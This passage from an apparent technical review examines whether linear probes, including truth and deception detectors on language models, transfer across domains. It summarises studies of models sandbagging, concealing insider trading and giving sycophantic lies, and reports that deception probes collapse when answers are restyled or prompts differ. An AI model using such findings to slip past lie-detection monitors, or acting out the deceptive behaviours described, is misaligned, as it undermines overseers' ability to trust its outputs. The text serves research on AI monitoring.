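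### From the angle to the error rate

Yang and colleagues derive the error of a red-fitted probe on blue objects in four steps.

1. The probe is the red shape direction scaled to length 1, w = u_red / ‖u_red‖.
2. From every blue activation, subtract the point halfway between the average blue square and the average blue circle. After this centring, blue squares average u_blue/2 and blue circles average −u_blue/2.
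3. The average score of a blue square is therefore w · u_blue/2. By the definition of α, this equals ‖u_blue‖α/2. For blue circles it is −‖u_blue‖α/2.
4. Assume that the scores within each blue class are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ_blue. The probe answers "square" when the score is positive, so it misclassifies a blue square when noise takes the score below zero. The chance of a mistake on a circle is the same by symmetry.

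With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, the result is

error ≈ Φ(−(‖u_blue‖ / (2σ_blue)) · α)

The ratio ‖u_blue‖/(2σ_blue) measures how clearly the layer separates blue squares from blue circles, and the next table sets it to 2. The AUROC column follows from the same assumptions. The last column gives the error of a probe along the direction halfway between u_red and u_blue. This column also assumes that red objects have the same ratio, that noise is equal in all directions, and that the researcher centres each colour separately.

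| α | Error of the red probe on blue objects | AUROC of the red probe on blue objects | Error of the halfway probe on either colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.998 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.92 | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 8% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.08 | 16% |

Failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction, as the last column shows. At α = −0.5, the red probe is wrong about most blue objects, yet another direction classifies 84% of both colours correctly. The researcher needs labelled examples of both colours to find that direction. Under these assumptions, some direction beats chance in both contexts whenever α is above −1, so requiring that such a direction exists is a much weaker condition than requiring an abstraction score near 1.

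Negative scores also occur in real recordings. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded 726 neurons in people who chased prey around a screen with a joystick. A probe fitted to tell whether the player's avatar was on the left or the right had an accuracy of 0.73 when tested on the position of the prey being chased. For the other prey on the screen, the accuracy was 0.32, which is reliably below chance and means that the direction had reversed. The paper counts this as generalization too, since the position was still readable along the old direction. But without labelled data on the second prey, someone using the probe would not know to reverse its answers.

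We can't tell from an error rate alone whether two directions agree. By the formula, the red probe errs on 31% of blue objects if α is 1 and the ratio is 0.5, but also if α is 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The direction is shared in the first case but the blue signal is weak, while in the second the directions differ. Fitting a new probe on blue objects distinguishes the two cases. With equal noise in all directions, the new probe's error would still be 31% in the first case but would fall to 16% in the second.

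Two of the formula's assumptions matter in practice. The first is that the blue data are centred, which requires labelled blue examples or at least an unlabelled blue sample with as many squares as circles. A deployed probe usually keeps its old cut-off, so a shift in all scores can make its error far higher than the formula gives, even at α = 1. The second is that the probe is the difference between the two class averages, whereas logistic regression accounts for noise and may choose another direction. In a simulated network, the formula closely tracked the measured error throughout training.

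### How training sets the angle

A measured α applies to one pair of contexts. If researchers understood why training produces a high or low α, they would have some reason to expect the same elsewhere. Yang and colleagues work this out exactly for a simple two-layer network with no nonlinearities (functions such as ReLU, which networks apply to each number between layers). They train it by gradient descent on squared error and assume the output layer is always optimal for the current activations. The data vary in two binary properties, again shape and colour.

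The combination of shape and colour can be present in the inputs, in the target outputs, or in both. Let ν_x be its squared strength relative to shape in the inputs and ν_y the same ratio in the targets. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the targets are just the labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and α is 1, whatever the inputs look like. If ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 1/4, the square root is 1/2 and the hidden layer's α ends at 1/3, between the inputs' α of 0 and the targets' α of 0.6. In deeper networks of this type, the final layer's α is closer to that of the targets. With six hidden layers and the same data, it would be 0.53.

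Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may not be negligible when a model learns to predict the next token, because the target is a sample from a distribution rather than a clean label. The law therefore does not generally guarantee that α will be 1 for language models.

The score may also fall during training. When initial weights are very small and shape dominates the combination, α rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time and then declines to its final value. A researcher who measures α at only one checkpoint could mistake that temporary value for the final one.

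Nonlinearities weaken these results. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that two common types of nonlinearity never raise a positive α and generally lower it, so the directions agree less after the nonlinearity. With ReLU and some further symmetry assumptions, clean labels guarantee α = 1 only if ν_x is at most 1, and α falls towards −1 as ν_x grows. In small image networks trained on red and blue cubes and spheres, final α was higher in deeper networks and in later layers, as the simpler theory predicts. In one of these networks, α levelled off well below 1.

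If nonlinearities reduce α, removing one should increase it. Yang and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a large image model from Meta, with 4,000 pictures of the cubes and spheres. At each of its 24 layers in turn, they replaced the MLP's nonlinearity with a function that passes numbers through unchanged and measured α in that layer's output. α for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer.

They also tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, on 18 bilingual concepts such as English to Spanish. Each concept had 80 word pairs, such as "water" and "agua". They subtracted one word's activations from the other's to get 80 directions per concept, and scored each concept by the average cosine similarity between its directions. With the nonlinearity removed from the last layer, the score rose for every concept, and the average rose from 0.207 to 0.242. They then fitted probes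 on 40 of the pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested them on the other 40. Average probe accuracy rose from 0.944 to 0.953 with the nonlinearity removed. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for every concept except French to Spanish, where it fell from 0.850 to 0.838.

Probes reach 94% even though the directions have an average similarity of only 0.2, because a probe uses many pairs at once and the differences peculiar to single words partly cancel out. If all the difference vectors had the same length, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine similarity of about 0.43 with a new one.

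The Gemma result supports the theory's prediction about nonlinearities, but the probes were tested on the same sort of everyday words they were trained on, presented one at a time. A harder test would fit the probes on single words and apply them to legal contracts or song lyrics. A one-point improvement on a random split of a word list does not indicate how much the method would help there.

### Decoding the domain from the activations

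Some researchers instead ask whether a probe can identify which domain an input came from. If it can't, the network has produced the same distribution of activations for both domains, and the representation is called invariant. Many methods train networks towards invariance in the hope that they will work in new domains. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes the common adversarial approach, in which a second network is trained to identify the domain from the first network's activations, and the first is trained to make that difficult.

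*OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) applied 22 training methods from DomainBed, a standard test suite for image networks, to four datasets. In one dataset, the domains were rotation angles of handwritten digits. In another, PACS, they were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, such as dogs and guitars. Each network was trained on all domains but one, and its score on the remaining domain measured generalization. Linear probes were then trained at each layer to identify which of the training domains an image came from.

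None of the methods removed domain information completely. The probes beat chance on all four datasets, though only slightly on a dataset of coloured digits. Rotation was easiest to decode from the lowest layers, and visual style from the middle ones. Since a later layer cannot contain more information about the domain than the layer it was computed from, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers put the information about style into a more linear form.

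Domain-probe accuracy on the last layer was a poor predictor of generalization. The methods CDANN and CORAL scored almost the same on unseen rotations (0.97 and 0.98), but the domain probes on their last layers had accuracies of 0.55 and 0.26. Across methods, networks whose domains were easier to decode tended to generalize better on three of the four datasets, but on VLCS most of the correlations were negative. The positive correlations should be read with some caution because Zhu and colleagues excluded methods whose scores differed strongly from published ones. On PACS, this removed DANN and CDANN, two adversarial methods that train directly for invariance. The networks were also small by current standards, and the probes were not tested on recognizing the held-out domain.

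A representation can be general and still contain the domain. In the shape and colour table, the second number identifies the colour of every object, so colour is perfectly decodable. The shape probe fitted on red objects is (4, 0, 2) scaled to length 1, so it gives the second number no weight. If the third number were zero throughout, α would be 1 and colour would still be decodable. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) makes the same point about brain recordings, that an abstract representation of one variable does not simply discard the others.

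A model may also need information about the domain to do its task. A language model that continues a Spanish text has to keep track of the language, even if it encodes the truth of a statement the same way in every language. A network that encodes a digit's rotation can take it into account when identifying the digit, which is one interpretation of the positive correlations in *OOD-Probe*.

### Why invariance does not guarantee transfer

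An invariant representation is not sufficient for transfer. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which the representation is invariant and the classifier has a small error in the original domain, but adaptation to the new domain fails. It fails because of conditional shift, which means that the distribution of inputs within each class changes between the domains.

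Suppose, for example, that a layer outputs a single number. For geography statements, it is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. For law statements, the signs are reversed. Half of the statements in each domain are true, so both domains produce +1 and −1 equally often, and no probe on this layer can identify the domain. A truth probe fitted on geography makes no errors there but misclassifies every law statement.

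Invariance can even make errors unavoidable when the domains contain different proportions of true statements. Suppose half of the geography statements are true but 90% of the law statements are. If the activations have the same distribution in both domains, any fixed probe will answer "true" equally often in both. A probe that is perfect on geography answers "true" half the time, so it must be wrong about at least 40% of the law statements. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* gives a lower limit on the combined error in the two domains that also applies to partly invariant representations. When the label proportions differ, this limit rises as the activation distributions become more alike.

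Training for invariance may also discard information needed only in the new domain. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that researchers cannot observe the resulting error, because it does not appear in the original domain and they have no labels in the new one.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them. The source domain S is the one with labels for fitting, and the target domain T is the new one. Let f be any classifier in a class F, such as all linear probes on a given layer. Then

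ε_T(f) ≤ ε_S(f) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(f) and ε_T(f) are the source error and the target error, the shares of inputs that f misclassifies in each domain.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. For any two probes in F, compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. Half of d is the largest gap that any two probes produce.
- λ is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single probe in F can achieve. It is low only if one probe works well in both domains.

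Let f* be the probe that achieves λ. On target inputs, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where f and f* disagree, so ε_T(f) is at most ε_T(f*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½d. In the source, f and f* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(f) + ε_S(f*). Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(f*) + ε_T(f*) = λ.

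If a probe's source error is 0.03, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.05, its target error is at most 0.18. The researcher can measure the source error on labelled source data, and needs only unlabelled data from both domains for the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the divergence.

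This connects the bound to the domain probes in *OOD-Probe*. The bound is uninformative if some linear probe separates the two domains perfectly, because half the divergence is then 1 and the bound allows a target error of 100%. The shape and colour layer is an example, since a probe can read the colour without error. Geography and law statements are almost as easy to tell apart in a language model. A probe may still transfer well in these cases, because the bound is an upper limit on the error.

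The number of activations causes a further problem. When researchers estimate the divergence from m unlabelled examples per domain, Ben-David and colleagues add a term to the bound for sampling error,

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where v measures the flexibility of the class F and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For linear probes v is the number of activations plus one, so it is 8,193 in Llama-3.3-70B. With 100,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 5.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

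Restricting F to cut-offs on the score of one frozen probe can make both terms much smaller. The divergence then depends only on how the scores are distributed in the two domains. But λ may rise, because it is now small only if a single cut-off on that score works well in both.

Calculating λ requires labels from the target domain, because one of its two parts is an error rate there. Unlabelled target data can't replace them. In the earlier example, a layer outputs +1 for true geography statements and −1 for false ones, while law statements give +1 and −1 equally often. The law statements that give +1 could be the true ones or the false ones. The labelled geography data and the unlabelled law activations would be identical in both cases, but λ would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

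Any procedure that uses only these data must produce the same probe in both worlds. That probe's error rates on law in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A certificate based only on source labels can therefore be valid in both worlds only if it allows for an error of at least 50%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intend their method for cases where there is independent reason to believe that λ is small, such as a spam filter for a new user who largely agrees with other users about what spam is.

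A researcher who has labelled examples from the target domain can measure the probe's error there, but the result holds only for that domain. The two-worlds argument applies however many source domains there are, so a probe that has passed in ten domains can still fail in an eleventh. Ruling out that failure requires labels from the eleventh domain or an assumption about how it resembles the other ten.

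## Truth and deception probes across domains

Researchers have run such transfer tests most often on truth, partly because a probe that detected falsehood in every domain could serve as a lie detector. Some groups report a truth direction that works across topics and kinds of sentence, while others find a different direction for each task.

### The dispute over a shared truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations for short factual statements, and it could tell true statements from false ones on a topic excluded from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements containing the word "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned something that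 correlates with truth only in its training data.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replied that large enough models do represent the truth of such statements linearly. A probe fitted on affirmative and negated statements about one topic transferred to other topics, but a probe fitted only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones. The reason for this failure remained unclear.

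Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

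The product τp is the truth of the statement without its "not", so this is a case of the exclusive-or problem. A probe fitted on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, but truth in negated statements lies along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and equally long, the probe does no better than guessing on negated statements.

Fitting on both forms separates the two directions. In Llama 3 8B, t_G distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across both forms. Bürger and colleagues then left out one of six topics at a time, such as chemical symbols or Spanish vocabulary. Logistic regression fitted on the other five topics averaged 94.6% accuracy on the missing one, and their own method, which uses t_G and a correction for polarity, averaged 93.9%. They also tested both methods on 104 role-played replies, including one in which an estate agent hides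 a termite problem from a buyer. Fitted only on simple statements, their method correctly classified 93.8% of the replies as honest or lying, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

Some of the information in these activations was topic-specific. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics.

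Probes also transfer better when they are trained on more varied data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and found that dataset diversity mattered more for transfer than the number of examples. They take this as support for the idea that a single boundary separates a model's correct and incorrect outputs.

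Other groups found little transfer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) fitted error probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets. Azizian and colleagues report that these probes failed on one another's data, and they also found little transfer in their own tests of seven tasks on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, but those for biology questions and mathematics problems did not transfer to other tasks. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which use only a few of the layer's 3,584 activations. For most pairs of tasks, the activations chosen overlapped by less than 15%.

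Part of the conflict may come from the labels. Bürger and colleagues labelled statements written by researchers, whereas Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may have no better answer available, so its activations need not mark the answer as false. A probe can then succeed only by detecting signs that an error is likely, and those signs could easily differ between arithmetic and biology.

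Azizian and colleagues call most of their probe directions nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarities are below 0.5. That threshold is loose, because two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero. Even 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities between directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in five models. No pair has a similarity above 0.31, and most are below 0.17 in absolute value.

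### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by testing many domains on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They had a language model write about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional), half of them true, and filtered the statements by hand. They adapted 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset for ethical truth. They also used three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive, by concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), or playing a role that calls for a lie.

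They added two datasets. The first contains sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. The honest examples used the same question and claim of expertise, but the user's answer matched the model's original one. Llama-3.3-70B switched in 8.5% of cases.

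The second new dataset prompts the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects false statements, so the dataset labels true statements as lies.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five truth types also worked on one another's datasets; for example, a probe fitted on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two new datasets. In the other direction, a probe fitted on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional truth.

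The probe fitted on the expectation-inverted data, whose labels marked false statements as honest, scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Swapping the labels turns this into about 0.72, so the probe had partly learned to recognise literal falsehood.

Ying and colleagues then fitted a joint probe on all the datasets. It performed about as well on each dataset as the best single-dataset probe. They conclude that domain-general truth directions exist and that the single-dataset probes had missed them.

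### What a good joint probe shows

A joint probe can classify statements correctly in several domains even when those domains share no truth direction. In the earlier toy layer, the truth directions for geography and logic, e₁ and e₂, were at right angles, yet the probe e₁ + e₂ classified every statement in both domains correctly. Testing the probe on new statements from the same two domains would not reveal the problem. Testing it on a third domain, with its own direction e₃ at right angles to both, would reveal it, because the probe would give every statement there a score of zero.

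A slightly richer model shows how sharing affects the result. Let the truth direction in domain k be

u_k = a g + b s_k

where g is a direction common to all domains and s_k belongs to domain k alone. All of these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and a² + b² = 1. True statements average u_k and false ones −u_k. The joint probe for n domains is the sum of their truth directions:

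w = n a g + b (s₁ + … + s_n)

Its length is √(n²a² + nb²). Multiplying w by u_k and dividing by this length gives the average score of a true statement:

- in a domain used for fitting, (na² + b²) / √(n²a² + nb²)
- in a new domain, na² / √(n²a² + nb²)

If nothing is shared, a is 0, so the first score is 1/√n and the second is 0. The table converts the scores into AUROCs, assuming normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. "Half shared" means a² = b² = 1/2, which gives an abstraction score of 0.5 between any two domains.

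| Domains used for fitting | Nothing shared: AUROC on those domains | Nothing shared: AUROC on a new domain | Half shared: AUROC on those domains | Half shared: AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With two domains, the joint probe scores almost the same on those domains whether or not they share anything, but on a new domain it scores 0.95 if they do and 0.50 if they don't. The joint score becomes more informative as the number of domains grows, at a rate that depends on the noise. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, a joint probe for ten domains with nothing in common would still have an AUROC of 0.99 on them.

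The way to distinguish a shared representation from a sum of unrelated codes is therefore to fit the probe on all domains but one and score it on the one left out. Ying and colleagues cross-validated their joint probe by splitting each dataset into five parts and testing on the part left out, so every domain in the test was also in the fitting data. For the five truth types, the strong transfer between single-domain probes is separate evidence that something is shared. The two new lying datasets lack such evidence, and the joint probe may have added up unrelated codes.

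A probe that succeeds on both the expectation-inverted data and the empirical statements must rank true statements above false ones in one dataset and below them in the other. No linear probe could do that if the layer encoded only literal truth, along a single direction. The joint probe must have used other information, perhaps a representation of honesty that takes the prompt into account or one specific to the expectation-inverted data. Ying and colleagues suggest that universal directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

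Azizian and colleagues fitted probes on six of their seven tasks and tested them on the seventh, where they did substantially worse than a probe fitted on that task directly. The best weighted sum they found of the six other tasks' directions also did worse, even though they used labels from the seventh task to choose the weights. A probe fitted on all seven tasks together performed about as well as the plain sum of seven separately fitted probes. These results are close to the "nothing shared" case, although the transfer among general-knowledge questions rules out the extreme version.

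Azizian and colleagues tested a more flexible probe, a network that routes each answer to some of 16 small classifiers. On the held-out task, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. They also tried raising the threshold so that the probe would accept fewer wrong answers on an unseen task. The most cautious method reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted from 34% to 9%, but the share of correct answers accepted fell from 52% to 24%.

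Bürger and colleagues' leave-one-topic-out results and Liu and colleagues' finding that diverse datasets improve transfer both look more like the "half shared" case. In the model, the score on a new domain rises with the number of training domains only if a is above zero. The two sides can both be right, because going from cities and inventors to chemical symbols is a much smaller step than going from trivia to mathematics.

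Auditors have begun to use the same design to test lie-detection probes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on one setting of Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and lying replies, and tests them on up to three others to see whether they detect lying in general.

### Comparing directions by their scores

Ying and colleagues also asked why transfer succeeds for some pairs of domains. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions was a mediocre guide, accounting for 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs (R² = 0.56). It was close to zero for most pairs, including some with excellent transfer. They replaced it with a version weighted by the covariance of the test data, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

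cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's activations. This measure had an R² of 0.98.

Suppose a layer has two numbers that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes differ only in their weight on the second number, which hardly varies, so they score most inputs alike. In Llama-3.3-70B, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions account for most of the variation in these data, and differences in the rest can make the ordinary cosine similarity low even when two probes score most inputs alike.

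The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it sounds because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations). One probe is fitted to the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well there. Fitting the test-domain probe requires labels from that domain, so the measure can be used to explain a transfer result but not to predict transfer to a domain without labels.

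The finding does weaken one argument against shared truth directions. Low ordinary cosine similarities, such as those in *Correctness Is a Direction*, do not establish that a model encodes truth separately for two tasks. The finding does not weaken the evidence from the failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured, because they used error rates rather than angles.

### Erasing truth from the activations

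If a joint probe can't separate shared from specific directions, removing directions might. Ying and colleagues used two procedures for this.

The researchers fitted a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another on what remained, and repeated this to obtain several orthogonal directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally fitted probes on one domain at a time. Most of the single-domain directions classified their own domain well and were near chance on the others.

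The second stage provides good evidence that domain-specific directions exist. The first stage has the same weakness as the joint probe, because in the toy layer it would extract e₁ + e₂ and label it domain-general.

The other procedure, LEACE, changes the activations so that no linear probe can read a chosen label from them. Ying and colleagues used it to erase truth for one of the five types and then refitted probes on every domain. Probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own data, which would not have happened if truth had only a single direction shared by all domains. However, the refitted probes transferred less well between domains. A probe might still work in some domains and fail completely in others, depending on which type the researchers had erased.

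This rules out a single shared direction as the layer's only code for truth. It also counts against fully separate codes, since erasing one would not disturb transfer between other domains. In a simple model that Ying and colleagues fitted to the transfer and erasure results, directions common to three to six domains accounted for most of the shared structure. They call this the truthfulness spectrum.

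### Changes in training and the effect of steering

The amount of sharing also depends on how developers train the model. In the base versions of two Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, which had only learned to predict text, probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59 respectively.

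Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only a correlation, and in the Qwen models they tested, the difference appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more strongly. But the result implies that a transfer test on a base model provides little evidence about the assistant built from it, so developers would have to repeat the test after further training.

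Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depend on these directions. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. While Llama-3.1-8B processed each question, they added a truth direction to the output of one layer and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies those odds by about 0.93. Neither change is large enough to alter many answers, and Ying and colleagues describe the effect as a change in confidence.

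The general direction thus looks useful for monitoring but not for steering. One explanation is that it is a sum of specific directions, and the model uses only those. Another is that the test favoured the specific directions, since all the questions were factual and the general direction was partly fitted to sycophantic lies, whose own specific direction did even more damage. The experiment covers only one model and one task, so the general direction may still matter elsewhere.

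### Restricting a probe to fewer directions

If a layer contains both shared and specific directions, an ordinary probe will use whichever ones predict its training labels. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead tried restricting the probe to principal components that are likely to transfer. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and each later one is the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

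Researchers computed the top 100 components for role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted deception probes on those lies. They then tested the probes on three other datasets. In one, a simulated trader reports on a deal to its manager and may conceal that it used inside information. In another, the trader must confirm or deny having used inside information. The third contains examples of sandbagging.

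Yoo and Skapars searched for components that transfer by starting from an empty set and repeatedly adding the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-played lies, but they used target labels to choose the components. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

They then tried to choose components without using target labels. For each component, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values, described how they differed, and rated how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The new probe used the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

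| AUROC on the target | Trader's report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe fitted on the target itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Selecting by description closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the trader's report and 25% for sandbagging. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the trader's denial, which left little room for improvement.

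Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the search with target labels is weak evidence that this subspace encodes deception in general. Even if the components had no common meaning across datasets, the weight that a component received from the role-played lies would have the right sign for the target about half the time by chance. A search with target labels could keep the components with the right sign and drop the others, and the resulting probe would transfer well. The chosen components also differed between the three targets, and the two trading datasets had none in common, even though they concern the same kind of deception.

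The selection by description is better evidence because it used no target data. One of the selected components contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which plausibly applies to many lies. But honest people also deny things, and the gain on sandbagging was small. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source dataset, and did not test whether the model uses these components.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions before looking at any labelled lies. They instructed Llama 3.2 3B to answer the same ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character. The first principal component of these vectors separated the deceptive characters from the honest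 ones, and the model's default assistant fell near the honest group.

They then reduced each reply in five deception datasets to three numbers, its positions along the first three components, and trained probes on those. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations, and the gains were largest where transfer had been poor. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the three-number probes sometimes did worse. This is what one would expect if the three components leave out dataset-specific cues, which help only when a probe is tested on the dataset it was trained on.

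They repeated the procedure for sycophancy with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The persona components improved transfer between the groups. Components computed jointly from deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer from one behaviour to the other.

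These results suggest that the activations contain something common to several kinds of deception, and that the choice of coordinates can make it easier to find. The results come from two small Llama models, and some test sets had as few as 22 examples. Mahadik and Skapars also explored several other families of characters, so a test on new datasets would be more convincing.

### Transfer that follows the prompt or the style

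A high score in a new domain can also mislead if the domains share something besides the concept that the probe can detect. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fitted probes on a small Qwen model to distinguish lies from honest answers about geography, science and history, with 12 facts per domain. Each probe scored a perfect 1.000 on both of the other domains.

However, all the lies came from prompts that began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected only the fiction game would also score 1.000 in every domain. In a related test across languages, padding the honest prompts to the same length as the others left the scores at 1.000. This rules out length as an explanation, but the prompts still differ in content. A stricter test would include true answers given within the fiction game, so that the game no longer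 appears only with lies.

Nyoma did test a second way of eliciting lies, in which the model had to bluff an opponent into believing something false. This test described each input by its similarity to 48 fixed prompts, which makes activations from different models comparable. Probes fitted on one format and tested on the other had an average AUROC of 0.873 within the same family of models and 0.821 across families. These scores are well above chance, so the fiction template cannot fully explain the probes' success, but the drop from 1.000 indicates that the original result depended partly on it. Adding the probe's direction to honest runs did not produce a plausible lie in any of eight cases, consistent with the weak steering effects Ying and colleagues found.

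In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes trained to distinguish between answers that Google's Gemma 3 models gave under honest and deceptive instructions. Kumar then kept the task the same but had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC without a style | Average AUROC over eight styles |
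|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data largely solved the problem. On the other four styles, the new probes averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data.

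This comparison overstates the benefit for the largest model, because the two experiments used different layers. The drop to 0.485 was at layer 27. At layer 34, where Kumar fitted the improved probe, a probe without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery came from changing the layer, and the added styles contributed about 0.06. Both layers gave almost perfect scores on unstyled text, so a researcher could not have identified the more robust layer from those scores.

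Even the robust probes may not detect lies. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The original probes scored these examples as highly as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the 4-billion and 27-billion models. These results fit a probe that detects deceptive instructions better than one that detects lies. Training on several styles does not separate the two possibilities, because the instruction stays the same in every style.

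Probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception and sometimes ranked examples in reverse. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted on instructed falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Refitting probes at the layer best suited to the target kind of deception did not improve transfer on average.

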